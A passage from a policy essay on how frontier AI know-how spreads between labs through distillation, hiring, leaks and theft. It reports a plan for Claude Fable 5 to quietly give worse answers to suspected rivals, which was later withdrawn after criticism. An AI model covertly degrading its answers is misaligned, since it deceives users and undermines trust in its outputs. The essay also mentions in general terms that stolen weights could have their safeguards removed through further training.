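Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. A trillion output tokens would cost $15 million at the list price of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Input tokens cost less and larger models cost more, so the company probably gave up tens of millions of dollars, or somewhat more.

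Blocking also affects honest customers. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, which presumably means that the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand. A business that sends 100,000 requests a day could lose up to 100 of them. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, even though the customer gets no answer. This makes repeated attempts expensive for a distiller, but an innocent customer may also pay for a request blocked by mistake.

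Developers have had to change their software as well. Many programs edit the earlier part of a long conversation, usually to shorten it or to give the model different tools. On Anthropic's newest models, a program that does this gets an error unless it discards the model's earlier reasoning. Discarding it can make the model write many more tokens, which the developer pays for. Anthropic applied the rule first to accounts opened since 31 August, where it saw the most abuse, and then to all accounts using its latest Fable and Mythos models. It offers other ways to make the common edits, and says leaving conversations unedited can lower costs because its servers can reuse earlier computation.

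### Weaker answers for suspected rivals

The system card for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic announced in June 2026, described a more aggressive measure. If a request appeared to be "targeting frontier LLM development", the model would give a slightly worse answer without telling the user. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the outcry that followed. Lambert called the plan "appalling". Critics said academics would no longer be able to test the model reliably, and nobody could trust a product that might become less intelligent without warning. A day after the announcement, Anthropic said it would instead pass such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user.

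This measure covers a spillover that hidden reasoning and bans mostly do not address. A rival can use Claude as a research assistant, to write training code or plan experiments, without training on its answers. This help becomes more valuable as models get better at AI research. The measure is hard to apply fairly, since a university researcher and a competitor's engineer may ask the same question.

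The secrecy was a bad idea, but it had a purpose. Distillers may train on poor answers unless a notice lets them identify and discard them. Anthropic gave up that advantage in return for its customers' trust when it made the change visible.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it judged the model too capable at hacking. It offered the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic's main concern was misuse, but the decision also kept the model's outputs from nearly everyone who might have wanted to distil it.

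Rivals still learned that a language model could be this good at finding and exploiting software flaws. They could also see from the published scores which skills had improved and by how much. Representative Bill Huizenga cited Mythos that month to support his bill against distillation.

However, rivals can't learn much from scores about how a developer achieved them. A larger model, better data or longer reinforcement learning could each produce similar scores. OpenAI's announcement of o1 had been more useful to rivals in this respect, because it named the training method. Rivals also had no access to Mythos, so they couldn't test it on their own problems, which is how outsiders usually find out what a new model does differently.

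About two months after the restricted release of Mythos, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is based on Mythos and has the same hacking abilities underneath its safeguards, according to Understanding AI. The only case in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report that involved Fable or Mythos-class models was an illicit distillation campaign, the American radio station WDBO reported. The restricted release therefore probably delayed distillation of this generation of Claude by only a couple of months.

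Such a delay loses the developer revenue that might have bought more compute. It also reduces outside scrutiny. Anyone can test a public model and publish the results, but the developer chooses who has access to a restricted one, so everyone else must rely largely on what the developer and its chosen testers report.

### Models that stay inside the company

Every model spends some time inside the company before release. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, expect developers to keep their best systems internal for longer as those systems become useful for AI research. If a company sells such a model, its competitors can use it to catch up. One example of an internal system is Google's coding assistant, which is trained on the company's own data and which Google encourages its engineers to use.

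Developers sometimes disclose internal models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, months before it planned to release anything comparable. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2 that it has no plans to release. Such disclosures give competitors part of the demonstration effect while keeping the models' outputs private.

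Delaney and Acharya worry that the gap between internal and public models could widen without outsiders noticing. A wider gap would also distort estimates of how closely followers trail the leader. Suppose a follower releases a model three months after the leader releases an equally capable one. If the leader had already used its model internally for six months, and the follower released its own immediately, the real lag is nine months. A shrinking public lag might therefore mean only that the leader is keeping its models internal for longer.

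Keeping a model internal slows followers but doesn't necessarily slow the frontier, because the leader can use the model for its own research while rivals can't. The leader loses revenue, however, and a laboratory that depends on sales to pay for chips can't withhold its best models indefinitely.

Developers can report the gap between their internal and released models to the government in confidence, which lets officials track it without helping rivals. Delaney and Acharya would require American laboratories to disclose their most capable internal systems, how they use them and how they protect them. They also suggest that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models before release, start its voluntary tests earlier in development.

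### Cooperation between laboratories

A distiller that one company blocks can turn to another, so each company's defences work better if its competitors have defences too. In April 2026, The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had recently begun sharing information to help detect distillation. The companies have published little about what they exchange. Anthropic argued in its October post that the cloud companies that host models must take part as well.

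Competitors that coordinate on security also have to consider antitrust law, which restricts agreements between them. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill meant to keep uncertainty about the law from deterring legitimate cooperation. For example, three large companies that warn each other about fraudulent accounts are protecting themselves, but if they agreed to refuse the same customers, they might also be shutting out a competitor.

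### American law

The United States appears to have adopted no law specifically against distillation by early December 2026. In an April memorandum, the White House warned of "industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities, and the security agencies issued their advisory in September, but neither document created a new offence.

The main proposal is Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. It would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly extract results from American models, and consider sanctions through the Commerce Department's trade blacklist or the president's emergency economic powers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in April, according to a commentary by Bahrad Sokhansanj first published by Lawfare. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), a Chinese article from July, says the full House had passed it, though this may be a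 mistaken reference to the committee's vote. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging the government to pass it.

A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, appeared in October. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between developers. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, described a push to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Any bill that has not passed before the new Congress convenes in January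 will lapse.

Existing law is poorly suited to distillation cases, as Huxiu explains. Prosecutors can seldom reach suspects abroad under the computer fraud statute. Under trade-secret law, a company would have to show that its model's outputs produced the abilities of a rival's model, and public evidence has not settled whether this happened with Chinese developers' models. Sokhansanj thinks policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes before they impose new restrictions.

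Supporters of the bills, including Hansen and George Whitesides, one of the October bill's sponsors, argue that the bills would allow more time for safety. The argument holds only if American laboratories use a longer lead to be more careful, and they could equally use it to keep developing at full speed.

Pat Harrigan, the bill's other sponsor, suspects that China is deliberately holding back. He told Johnson that Chinese developers can stay 6 to 12 months behind at 5 to 10 per cent of the cost, then spend the savings to overtake American companies if the American market falters. If he is right, their reliance on American models is partly a choice, and an American pause would slow them less than that reliance suggests. He gave no evidence of such a plan, and the savings would help only if Chinese companies could buy chips with them. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia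 and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped by then.

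## Staff moves, conversation and shared suppliers

Staff who move to a competitor can bring knowledge that never appeared in their old laboratory's papers or products. Filters on a model's outputs cannot prevent this, because the staff remember what they learned.

### What a researcher takes to the next job

The most useful knowledge an employee takes to a new laboratory may be a list of what failed. A laboratory might test twenty ideas for improving a model, keep two and publish nothing about the rest. Someone who worked on those tests can tell a new employer which eighteen to skip. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so this advice saves compute as well as time.

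Researchers also remember what works at scale, such as how quickly to adjust the weights of a very large model, how much code to mix with ordinary text, and what to do when a training run becomes unstable. A former DeepSeek engineer might have saved Zhipu some of its trouble with MLA. A researcher may also know what their old employer's next model is meant to do and which early results persuaded managers to fund it. These plans go out of date within months, but good judgement about which experiments to run stays useful for much longer.

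When someone moves to another lab, the old employer keeps the training code, the data and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. A setting that worked with that code, data and software may fail with the new lab's.

### General skill, trade secrets and non-competes

American law lets people use their general skill for a new employer but not their old employer's trade secrets. A trade secret is information, such as unpublished source code, that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The boundary is vague in AI research. Knowing that large models need smaller adjustments to their weights is general skill, but the exact schedule of adjustments for one unreleased model may be a trade secret, even if the researcher has it only in memory. The old employer would probably never find out that a rival had used it.

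California courts tend to favour the employee. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* cites a 2020 case in which Hooked Media sued Apple and lost, because hiring someone who knows a competitor's business is not in itself misappropriation of trade secrets. The court reasoned that letting a company sue a former employee for using his own knowledge in a new job would in effect impose a non-compete agreement after the fact.

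A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. California treats these agreements as void, and since January 2024 it has applied the ban to agreements signed in other states and let employees sue over them. It also rejects the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, under which courts elsewhere may act against a former employee whose new job is so similar to the old one that it would be hard not to use the former employer's secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all headquartered in the state, so a researcher can leave one of them and start at another immediately.

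Departing staff face stricter rules elsewhere. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year, on full pay. Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years for senior and technical staff if the employer pays compensation. When followers trail the leader by months, most of the plans and many of the settings a departing employee knows are out of date after a year.

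### xAI's suits

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tested these rules after eight of its engineers and executives allegedly left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. It first sued one of them, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied its source code to a personal account. Li denies wrongdoing, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*.

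In its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed the deletion of its confidential files. It also barred him from discussing the subject with those companies' staff. For a while the order had much the same effect as a non-compete, though the court acted because of the files, not his skill. OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li.

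xAI sued OpenAI the same month, and Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case in February 2026. Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, explains that the complaint described what the employees had done before they joined OpenAI, but nothing that OpenAI itself had done. xAI's earlier success against Li also counted against it. Since he never started work at OpenAI, xAI could not argue that OpenAI had used his files through him.

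xAI tried again with a narrower claim. It alleged that Li had revealed reinforcement learning and other post-training techniques behind its model Grok 4 in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. OpenAI wanted them, xAI claimed, because it was "lagging" in those areas (ARY News' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*). On 15 June Lin dismissed the case for good. She found that xAI had given no adequate reason to think OpenAI's engineers knew they were hearing trade secrets, and that merely receiving a secret is not the same as acquiring it under the statute. She also considered it routine to ask candidates about past work. xAI gave notice of an appeal on 13 July, and hours later OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs (Blumberg, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on as Apple secrets fight revs up*).

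If the ruling stands, a laboratory can learn a good deal from job interviews, including interviews with people it never hires, but it takes a legal risk if it asks for confidential material. In a suit filed against OpenAI in July, Apple alleges that OpenAI's hardware chief told candidates to bring prototypes and parts to their interviews. Apple has not yet proved this, and its case concerns devices, not AI models.

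Even a company with stronger evidence than xAI's would struggle to show that a rival had used its secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes a 2019 dispute over self-driving cars, in which an expert testified that the defendant could not have developed its software independently in ten weeks. The court accepted this as evidence of copying. The same argument would be risky in a case about language models. DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI did, but it had already published a suitable training algorithm months before either preview.

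### Evidence from job records

Wang and colleagues conducted the broadest study of AI hiring as a spillover, using about 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023. They searched job titles and descriptions for AI terms to identify about 1.2 million AI workers, then traced those workers' moves between employers. Their main sample is 3,502 listed American companies, of which 2,189 had hired AI workers from other firms.

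The researchers calculated an "AI pool" for each company, which was the average share of AI workers at the firms it had hired from in the previous five years, weighted by the number of hires. A company that hired three AI workers from a firm where 10 per cent of staff worked on AI, and one from a firm where 2 per cent did, would have a pool of 8 per cent. They then tested whether companies with larger pools had higher sales than others in the same industry with similar materials, capital and labour.

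Sales were higher where the pool was larger, but only slightly. The coefficient was about 0.005, so doubling the pool went with roughly 0.35 per cent higher sales. Earlier studies had found coefficients of 0.02 to 0.03 for ordinary IT workers, but they make up about 2 per cent of the workforce, while AI workers make up 0.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that AI spillovers are two to three times as large as IT spillovers relative to the number of workers involved.

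Successful companies may find it easier to hire from AI-intensive firms, so the study used differences between states in how strictly courts enforce non-competes. These differences affect who can move but should not otherwise affect the hiring company's sales. The effect remained positive.

The study also found that the benefit came mainly from hiring out of "flat" organisations and those that experiment a lot. But it measures flatness as the number of employees per management level, with a maximum of 12 levels. Very large employers therefore usually score as flat, so the result may partly reflect the advantages of hiring from big companies.

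Most companies in the study use AI in some other business. The hiring companies do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither had listed shares. Sales are also a poor measure of how fast a laboratory's models improve. The results make it more plausible that staff carry know-how between frontier laboratories, but give no estimate of how much.

### Moves between the laboratories

In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. These ratios suggest that Anthropic, then the smallest of the three, gained more staff from the other two than it lost to them, but they don't show how many people moved or what they knew.

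Reports show how quickly well-known researchers can move through several competitors. The table draws on *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple* (Outlook Business, 2026), *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) and *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab* (NDTV Profit).

| Researcher | Employers, in order |
|---|---|
| Ruoming Pang | Google; Apple from 2021; Meta from July 2025; OpenAI from February 2026 |
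| Luke Metz | OpenAI; Thinking Machines Lab; OpenAI again in 2026; Meta from August 2026 |
| Joshua Gross | Meta; OpenAI; Thinking Machines Lab from February 2025; Meta again in 2026 |

Researchers have also moved from American laboratories to Chinese ones. Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind in early 2025 to lead research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent later that year. DeepSeek seems to have relied very little on such moves. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China.

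### Meta's superintelligence group

Meta's hiring in 2025 is the closest thing we have to an experiment on how much know-how new hires bring with them. Its Llama 4 models, released that April, were a disappointment. That summer Mark Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, and recruited from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apple. Ruoming Pang, who came from Apple, was reportedly offered a package worth more than $200 million over several years.

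The group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 18, according to eWeek's *Meta Debuts ‘Muse Spark’ AI, Challenging Rival Models From OpenAI, Google*. Only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher than Muse Spark. Meta claims that it rebuilt its pre-training over nine months and can now match Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute.

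Meta would have improved even without the recruits, so they don't account for the whole gain. Muse Spark has modes in which it reasons before answering, which Maverick lacked. Reasoning raises scores on many benchmarks, and DeepSeek had published a way to train it in January 2025. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, keeping up with the field between the two releases would explain about a threefold saving, out of the tenfold total. The tenfold figure is also uncertain, because it was extrapolated from a series of small models and some methods' gains change with scale.

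*Life After Llama* lists Muse Spark's architecture, size, training data and training methods as undisclosed, so outsiders can't look for a rival's methods in it, although they could look for MLA in a Chinese open model. Meta admits that the model lags in programming and long agent tasks, even though its recruits included Anton Bakhtin, who had worked on Claude. Perhaps progress in these areas depends more on training environments and data, which his old employer kept.

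Wang and colleagues cited Meta's decision to cut about 600 AI jobs in October 2025 as a sign that star hires alone don't give a company new abilities. Muse Spark's scores have since made that example look weaker. The recruits probably helped Meta choose among known methods and avoid mistakes. But even with them and far more chips than most followers have, Meta took about nine months to come close to the leaders and did not overtake them.

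Some of what Meta built has since left with its staff. Pang ran the group's AI infrastructure for only about seven months and joined OpenAI before Muse Spark came out. Andrew Tulloch, a Thinking Machines co-founder whom Meta had hired, delayed leaving until Meta had launched the Muse family, Albergotti (2026) reported that September in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*.

### Founders who leave to start a rival

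Anthropic began when a group of OpenAI's senior researchers left together. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his co-founders included people who had worked on GPT-3 and on scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model improves with more compute and data. OpenAI had published papers on both in 2020, so any competitor could read the main results. The founders also knew how to run the experiments, and because they had done it as a team, they took with them knowledge that none of them had alone.

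Former OpenAI researchers started Anthropic in 2021 and trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022. The company needed outside money for chips and raised $124 million in its first funding round. Nobody can say how much longer an equally talented team without OpenAI experience would have taken. The move gave the field a second well-funded laboratory with its own chips, and that laboratory's products later pushed OpenAI to move faster. The field did not gain the researchers' full contribution, however, because OpenAI lost them.

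Thinking Machines Lab had a similar start but more trouble keeping its staff. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it, and it raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. NDTV Profit reports that Meta then hired five members of the founding team and that OpenAI also took senior staff, though Thinking Machines also recruited from Meta.

### Talk between researchers

Former colleagues stay friends, and researchers from competing laboratories meet at conferences and parties. Epoch AI lists gossip among the ways methods spread, but the evidence is almost entirely anecdotal. The best-known examples are second-hand, such as the report that rumours about Claude hurried OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT.

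Better evidence comes from an older industry, steel. In 1987 the economist Eric von Hippel described how engineers at competing American steel mills routinely helped each other with technical problems. Engineers who gave useful advice could expect some in return, and they mostly withheld anything that gave their firm a serious advantage. If AI researchers behave the same way, conversation spreads hints and confirmations more than complete methods. Hearing that a rival has given up on an approach can still save weeks of work. These exchanges also favour people who have something to offer and friends at rival laboratories, so a researcher in Hangzhou probably hears less from San Francisco laboratories than a researcher in that city does.

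### Suppliers with several customers

AI developers buy training data from specialist companies, which hire people to write solutions, grade answers and build training environments. An environment might be a copy of an office program with a set of tasks and code that checks whether the model completed them. The supplier can learn from the order alone which skills its customer wants to improve. A contract can forbid the supplier to resell the finished data, but its staff still learn what makes a task useful and can use that knowledge on the next customer's order.

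Scale AI served Google, OpenAI and Meta at the same time. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of it for about $14.3 billion, valuing the company at $29 billion. Reuters reported that month that Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million with it that year but now intended to leave. It also reported that customers feared exposing their research priorities to Meta. OpenAI wound down its work with Scale too. Google and OpenAI had presumably thought the leakage from sharing a supplier was tolerable until a rival owned nearly half of it. A breach at a shared supplier can also expose several laboratories at once.

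Cloud and chip companies pass on improvements more openly. Anthropic announced in 2024 that its engineers were writing low-level code for Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and contributing to the software Amazon provides with it. Other Trainium customers can benefit from that work, including OpenAI, which agreed to use the chip in 2026. Large orders from the leading laboratories also help pay for Nvidia's next generation of chips, which competing laboratories can then buy. American export controls limit this benefit for Chinese developers.

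Shared suppliers can also hold followers back. A factory can make only so many advanced chips a year, and those that go to the leader are unavailable to others. If the leader cut its orders, followers might get more chips sooner but lose some of the improvements that its spending pays for.

### Which way people move

Staff moves would help followers catch up only if know-how flowed mainly towards them. Epoch AI doubts it does. Some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France, but others go the opposite way, and many leave universities with little compute for companies with a lot.

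Higher pay draws people to the richer laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, it still finds about a twofold gap. It guesses that this partly explains why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

A rich company can still be behind, however. In 2025 Meta had plenty of money and chips but weak models, and could hire people who knew how to build better ones. A follower with few chips can't offer the same pay, and a researcher who joined it would have less compute to work with. Staff moves therefore probably help rich followers most, and do less for the Chinese companies that worry American officials.

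If the leading laboratory paused, researchers who wanted to keep building more capable models would have a reason to join a competitor, and they would take their knowledge with them. The pause could therefore speed up the spread of know-how for a time. The effect would fade as that knowledge became outdated, because the leader would no longer be running the experiments its staff learn from.

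## Theft, breaches and accidental exposure

A researcher who lawfully changes employers takes know-how but not files. Theft or a careless mistake can pass on the files themselves, including a finished model that its developer never meant to release.

### What a rival could take

The weights of a finished model are worth the most in the short term. A rival with enough chips could run the model about as well as its owner does. It could also remove the model's safeguards through further training, or train its own models on the outputs without filters or account limits. But it would not learn how the owner built the model, so it could not build the next one from the weights alone, though other files would help with that.

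| Item | What a rival could do with it | What the rival would still lack | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model, train it further, distil it | The method for building a successor | Months, until better models are available |
| Training code | Skip much of the engineering behind large training runs | Data, and chips that suit the code | A year or more on similar hardware |
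| Training data | Train its own models on it | Compute | Years for expert solutions, less for text that newer models can generate |
| Experiment results | Avoid ideas that failed | Staff who can tell whether a result holds in their own set-up | Months to years |
| Plans | Choose what to work on and when to launch | Nearly everything needed to do the work | Months |

The durations are rough estimates because there are too few known cases to measure them. A rival that took the weights, code and experiment results would be much better off than one that took only the weights, since it could catch up and then keep making progress.

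### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The case concerned this infrastructure for training models rather than the weights of any model.

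In 2023, while still at Google, Ding founded a company called Shanghai Zhisuan Technology and told investors that he could copy and improve Google's platform. He seems to have made little progress. The Wire China reports that he hired two full-time employees and one part-time, and that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them. A defence expert considered it "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild even part of Google's system from the documents.

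The defence chose that expert, but a Chinese company had raised a similar doubt before the thefts began. A recruiter told Ding that the company worried about hiring Google engineers because Google builds and integrates so much of its own infrastructure that its engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. The files would have been most useful to a large company that already designed AI chips and ran its own data centres. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft, which also design their own chips.

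A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge overturned the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The judge sentenced him to about a year in prison on 1 September. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding's lawyers told the court Zhisuan was defunct.

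The Justice Department is appealing the judge's decision, and in October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. The State Department said Zhisuan "has knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" the theft (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)). Because of the "or", this statement would be accurate even if Zhisuan had gained nothing. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the country's AI progress had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

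MiraclePlus denies that it invested in Zhisuan, The Straits Times reports in *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. But according to The Wire China's account of the trial, Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 that gave the incubator a 7 per cent stake. Either way, nobody has shown publicly that a rival AI developer built anything with Google's files.

### The intrusion at OpenAI

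In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), which reprints a *New York Times* article. OpenAI told its staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and executives believed the person had no ties to a foreign government. The *Times* revealed the intrusion in July 2024.

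Engineers' discussions can contain know-how that people rarely write down. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without describing its design, so any laboratory trying to match it would have wanted to read the forum. There is no public evidence that one did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, warned the board after the breach that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from foreign governments. OpenAI has said it disagrees with many of his later claims about its work.

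### Meta's first LLaMA

Meta's LLaMA is the best-known case of leaked weights. Meta announced the model in February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and anyone could download them. Within weeks, volunteers had written software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop, and hobbyists were training their own variants.

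The leak of Meta's LLaMA model mainly saved people the compute needed to train it, since Meta had already published a paper on how it built the model. Training the largest version took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb. Hobbyists and small developers gained the most. The leading laboratories gained little, because OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 less than two weeks later. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, which was better than the leaked model and free for most commercial uses, so people who used the leaked model were about four and a half months ahead of those who waited for Llama 2.

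### Claude Code and Mercor

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, in a routine update. The leak contained around 500,000 lines in about 1,900 files, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026). The code was for the harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions for using other programs and limits what it may do. The leak did not include Claude's weights. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said there had been no security breach.

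Copies appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub within hours. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the code included dozens of unreleased features that looked finished, such as an assistant that keeps working while its user is idle. Competitors could therefore see Anthropic's plans as well as its engineering. Anthropic used copyright law to have copies removed, but one programmer had already rewritten the code in other languages using AI tools, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*.

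Any company that makes a programming agent could have used the leaked code, but it is hard to tell whether one did. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven such agents, finds that OpenAI's Codex has adopted Claude Code's plug-in format and its terms for hooks, the points at which users can attach their own commands. OpenAI could have done this without the leak, because Anthropic documents both for outside developers. OpenAI publishes the source code of its own Codex command-line tool, so it presumably doesn't consider a harness one of its most valuable secrets.

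A few days before the Claude Code leak, Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 other files open to the public. They included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, so rivals learned of the model and its hacking abilities earlier than Anthropic intended.

At about the same time, intruders breached Mercor, a company that recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, and other laboratories began to reconsider their own work with the company, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026).

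The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the intruders may have obtained details of how the laboratories train their models. If so, a rival with the files could see which skills several competitors were paying to improve, and perhaps how they graded the results. None of these reports names a competitor that obtained the material.

Smaller mistakes can expose models too. Delaney and Acharya mention that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. This access doesn't necessarily give an outsider the weights, but it could let them query unreleased models. Followers also make such mistakes. In January 2025 security researchers found a way into DeepSeek's databases.

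### RAND's security levels

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for protecting model weights. Each level describes how capable an attacker a laboratory should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers that the defences should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal organisations and insiders |
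| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

Delaney and Acharya compare SL5 to the protection of nuclear weapons. They wrote in August 2025 that nobody could say exactly which level each leading laboratory had reached, but they pointed to Google's statement that it had aligned Gemini 2.5 with SL2. Google made this assessment itself, and its security may have improved since. Google has far more experience of defending large computer systems than younger AI companies do, so those companies were probably not all well ahead of it at the time. Ding was an insider at Google, and a laboratory that only meets SL2 should not expect to stop a skilled insider or a determined state.

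Higher security levels are expensive. Networks with no outside connection also slow research down and may put off staff who are used to working more openly. Companies have little reason to pay for security work that mostly benefits others, such as finding flaws in open-source software that the whole industry uses. The Mercor breach involved software of this kind. A company that waits for a serious theft before it acts will be late, because good security takes a long time to build.

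### Why the known cases are a lower bound

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft. Google questioned Ding in early December 2023, accepted his signed statement that he had deleted its confidential files, and closed the case. It reopened the case only because someone outside the company reported his presentation in Beijing. Companies that do notice a theft may keep quiet, as OpenAI did. A rival with stolen weights could hide the theft by using the model only internally, or by distilling it into a model of its own. To outsiders, the distilled model would look much like one distilled through a public interface.

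There have probably been more thefts than the public knows about, but this does not mean that rivals already have the best American models. If Anthropic's accusations are accurate, Chinese companies sent Claude tens of millions of requests through fraudulent accounts. They would have had much less reason to do this if they had Claude's weights, because they could have generated the same text on their own chips. The requests are weak evidence that these companies did not have the weights at the time, although they could also have been short of chips and used Anthropic's instead.

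### How quickly stolen weights lose value

Papers, distillation and new staff help a follower shorten its lag, usually over months, whereas stolen weights can remove nearly all of it at once. Delaney and Acharya point out that a follower would have to steal a model before its release to reach the frontier this way, because by the time a model is public, its developer often has a better one internally.

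Suppose a developer is nine months behind the leader. It steals the leader's newest internal model and takes a month to get it running, so it is now one month behind. If it cannot improve the model and the leader keeps working, it falls another month behind every month. Nine months after the theft, its own research would have produced an equally good model. The theft has given it eight months' use of a better model, and it is nine months behind again.

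A stolen or leaked model also saves less money as it ages. Delaney and Acharya put the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year and chip prices stay the same, training an equally good model would cost about $580 million six months later and $330 million after a year.

This reasoning assumes that the thief can't use the stolen model to build a better one. Delaney and Acharya worry most about models that can do AI research, because a thief could put many copies to work on a successor. They think China could gain the most, because it has more energy infrastructure and is willing to build on a large scale. But the copies would need chips to run and to carry out experiments, so a follower with few chips would benefit less.

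The stolen weights also lose value more slowly if the frontier stops advancing. In the example, suppose the leader pauses on the day of the theft and no other laboratory overtakes it. A month later the follower has caught up, and it stays level with the leader for the whole pause even if its own research makes no progress.

A developer that wants to slow down therefore has to consider which step to stop at. If it trains a model and then withholds it, rivals can't distil the model and may learn little about what it can do, but someone can still steal the weights. A withheld model is also a more attractive target than a public one, because a thief couldn't get anything as good elsewhere. If the developer stops before training, there are no new weights to steal, though it still has to protect its older models, code and experiment results. A slowdown would at least make that protection easier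 to put in place, since isolated networks and stricter access do less harm when researchers aren't hurrying to finish the next model.

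## How large the spillovers are and how fast they arrive

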